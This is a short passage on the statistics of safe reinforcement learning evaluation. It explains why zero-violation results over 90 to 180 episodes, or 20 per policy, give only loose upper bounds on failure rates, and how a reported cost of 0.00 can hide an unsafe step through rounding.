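Only scores near zero give much information about how often something goes wrong, and even they give little about rare events. Suppose none of the 180 episodes in a full evaluation contains a violation. The zero-failure calculation then gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.7%, which is 17 times a limit of one in a thousand. With 90 episodes, the bound is 3.3%. These bounds apply to the average over nine different policies. A user who deploys one of them can rely only on that policy's 20 episodes, and 20 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

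A reported cost of 0.00 doesn't guarantee that an agent took no unsafe steps. A single unsafe step in PDOCRL's 90 episodes would raise the average cost by at most 0.0006, which rounds to 0.00.
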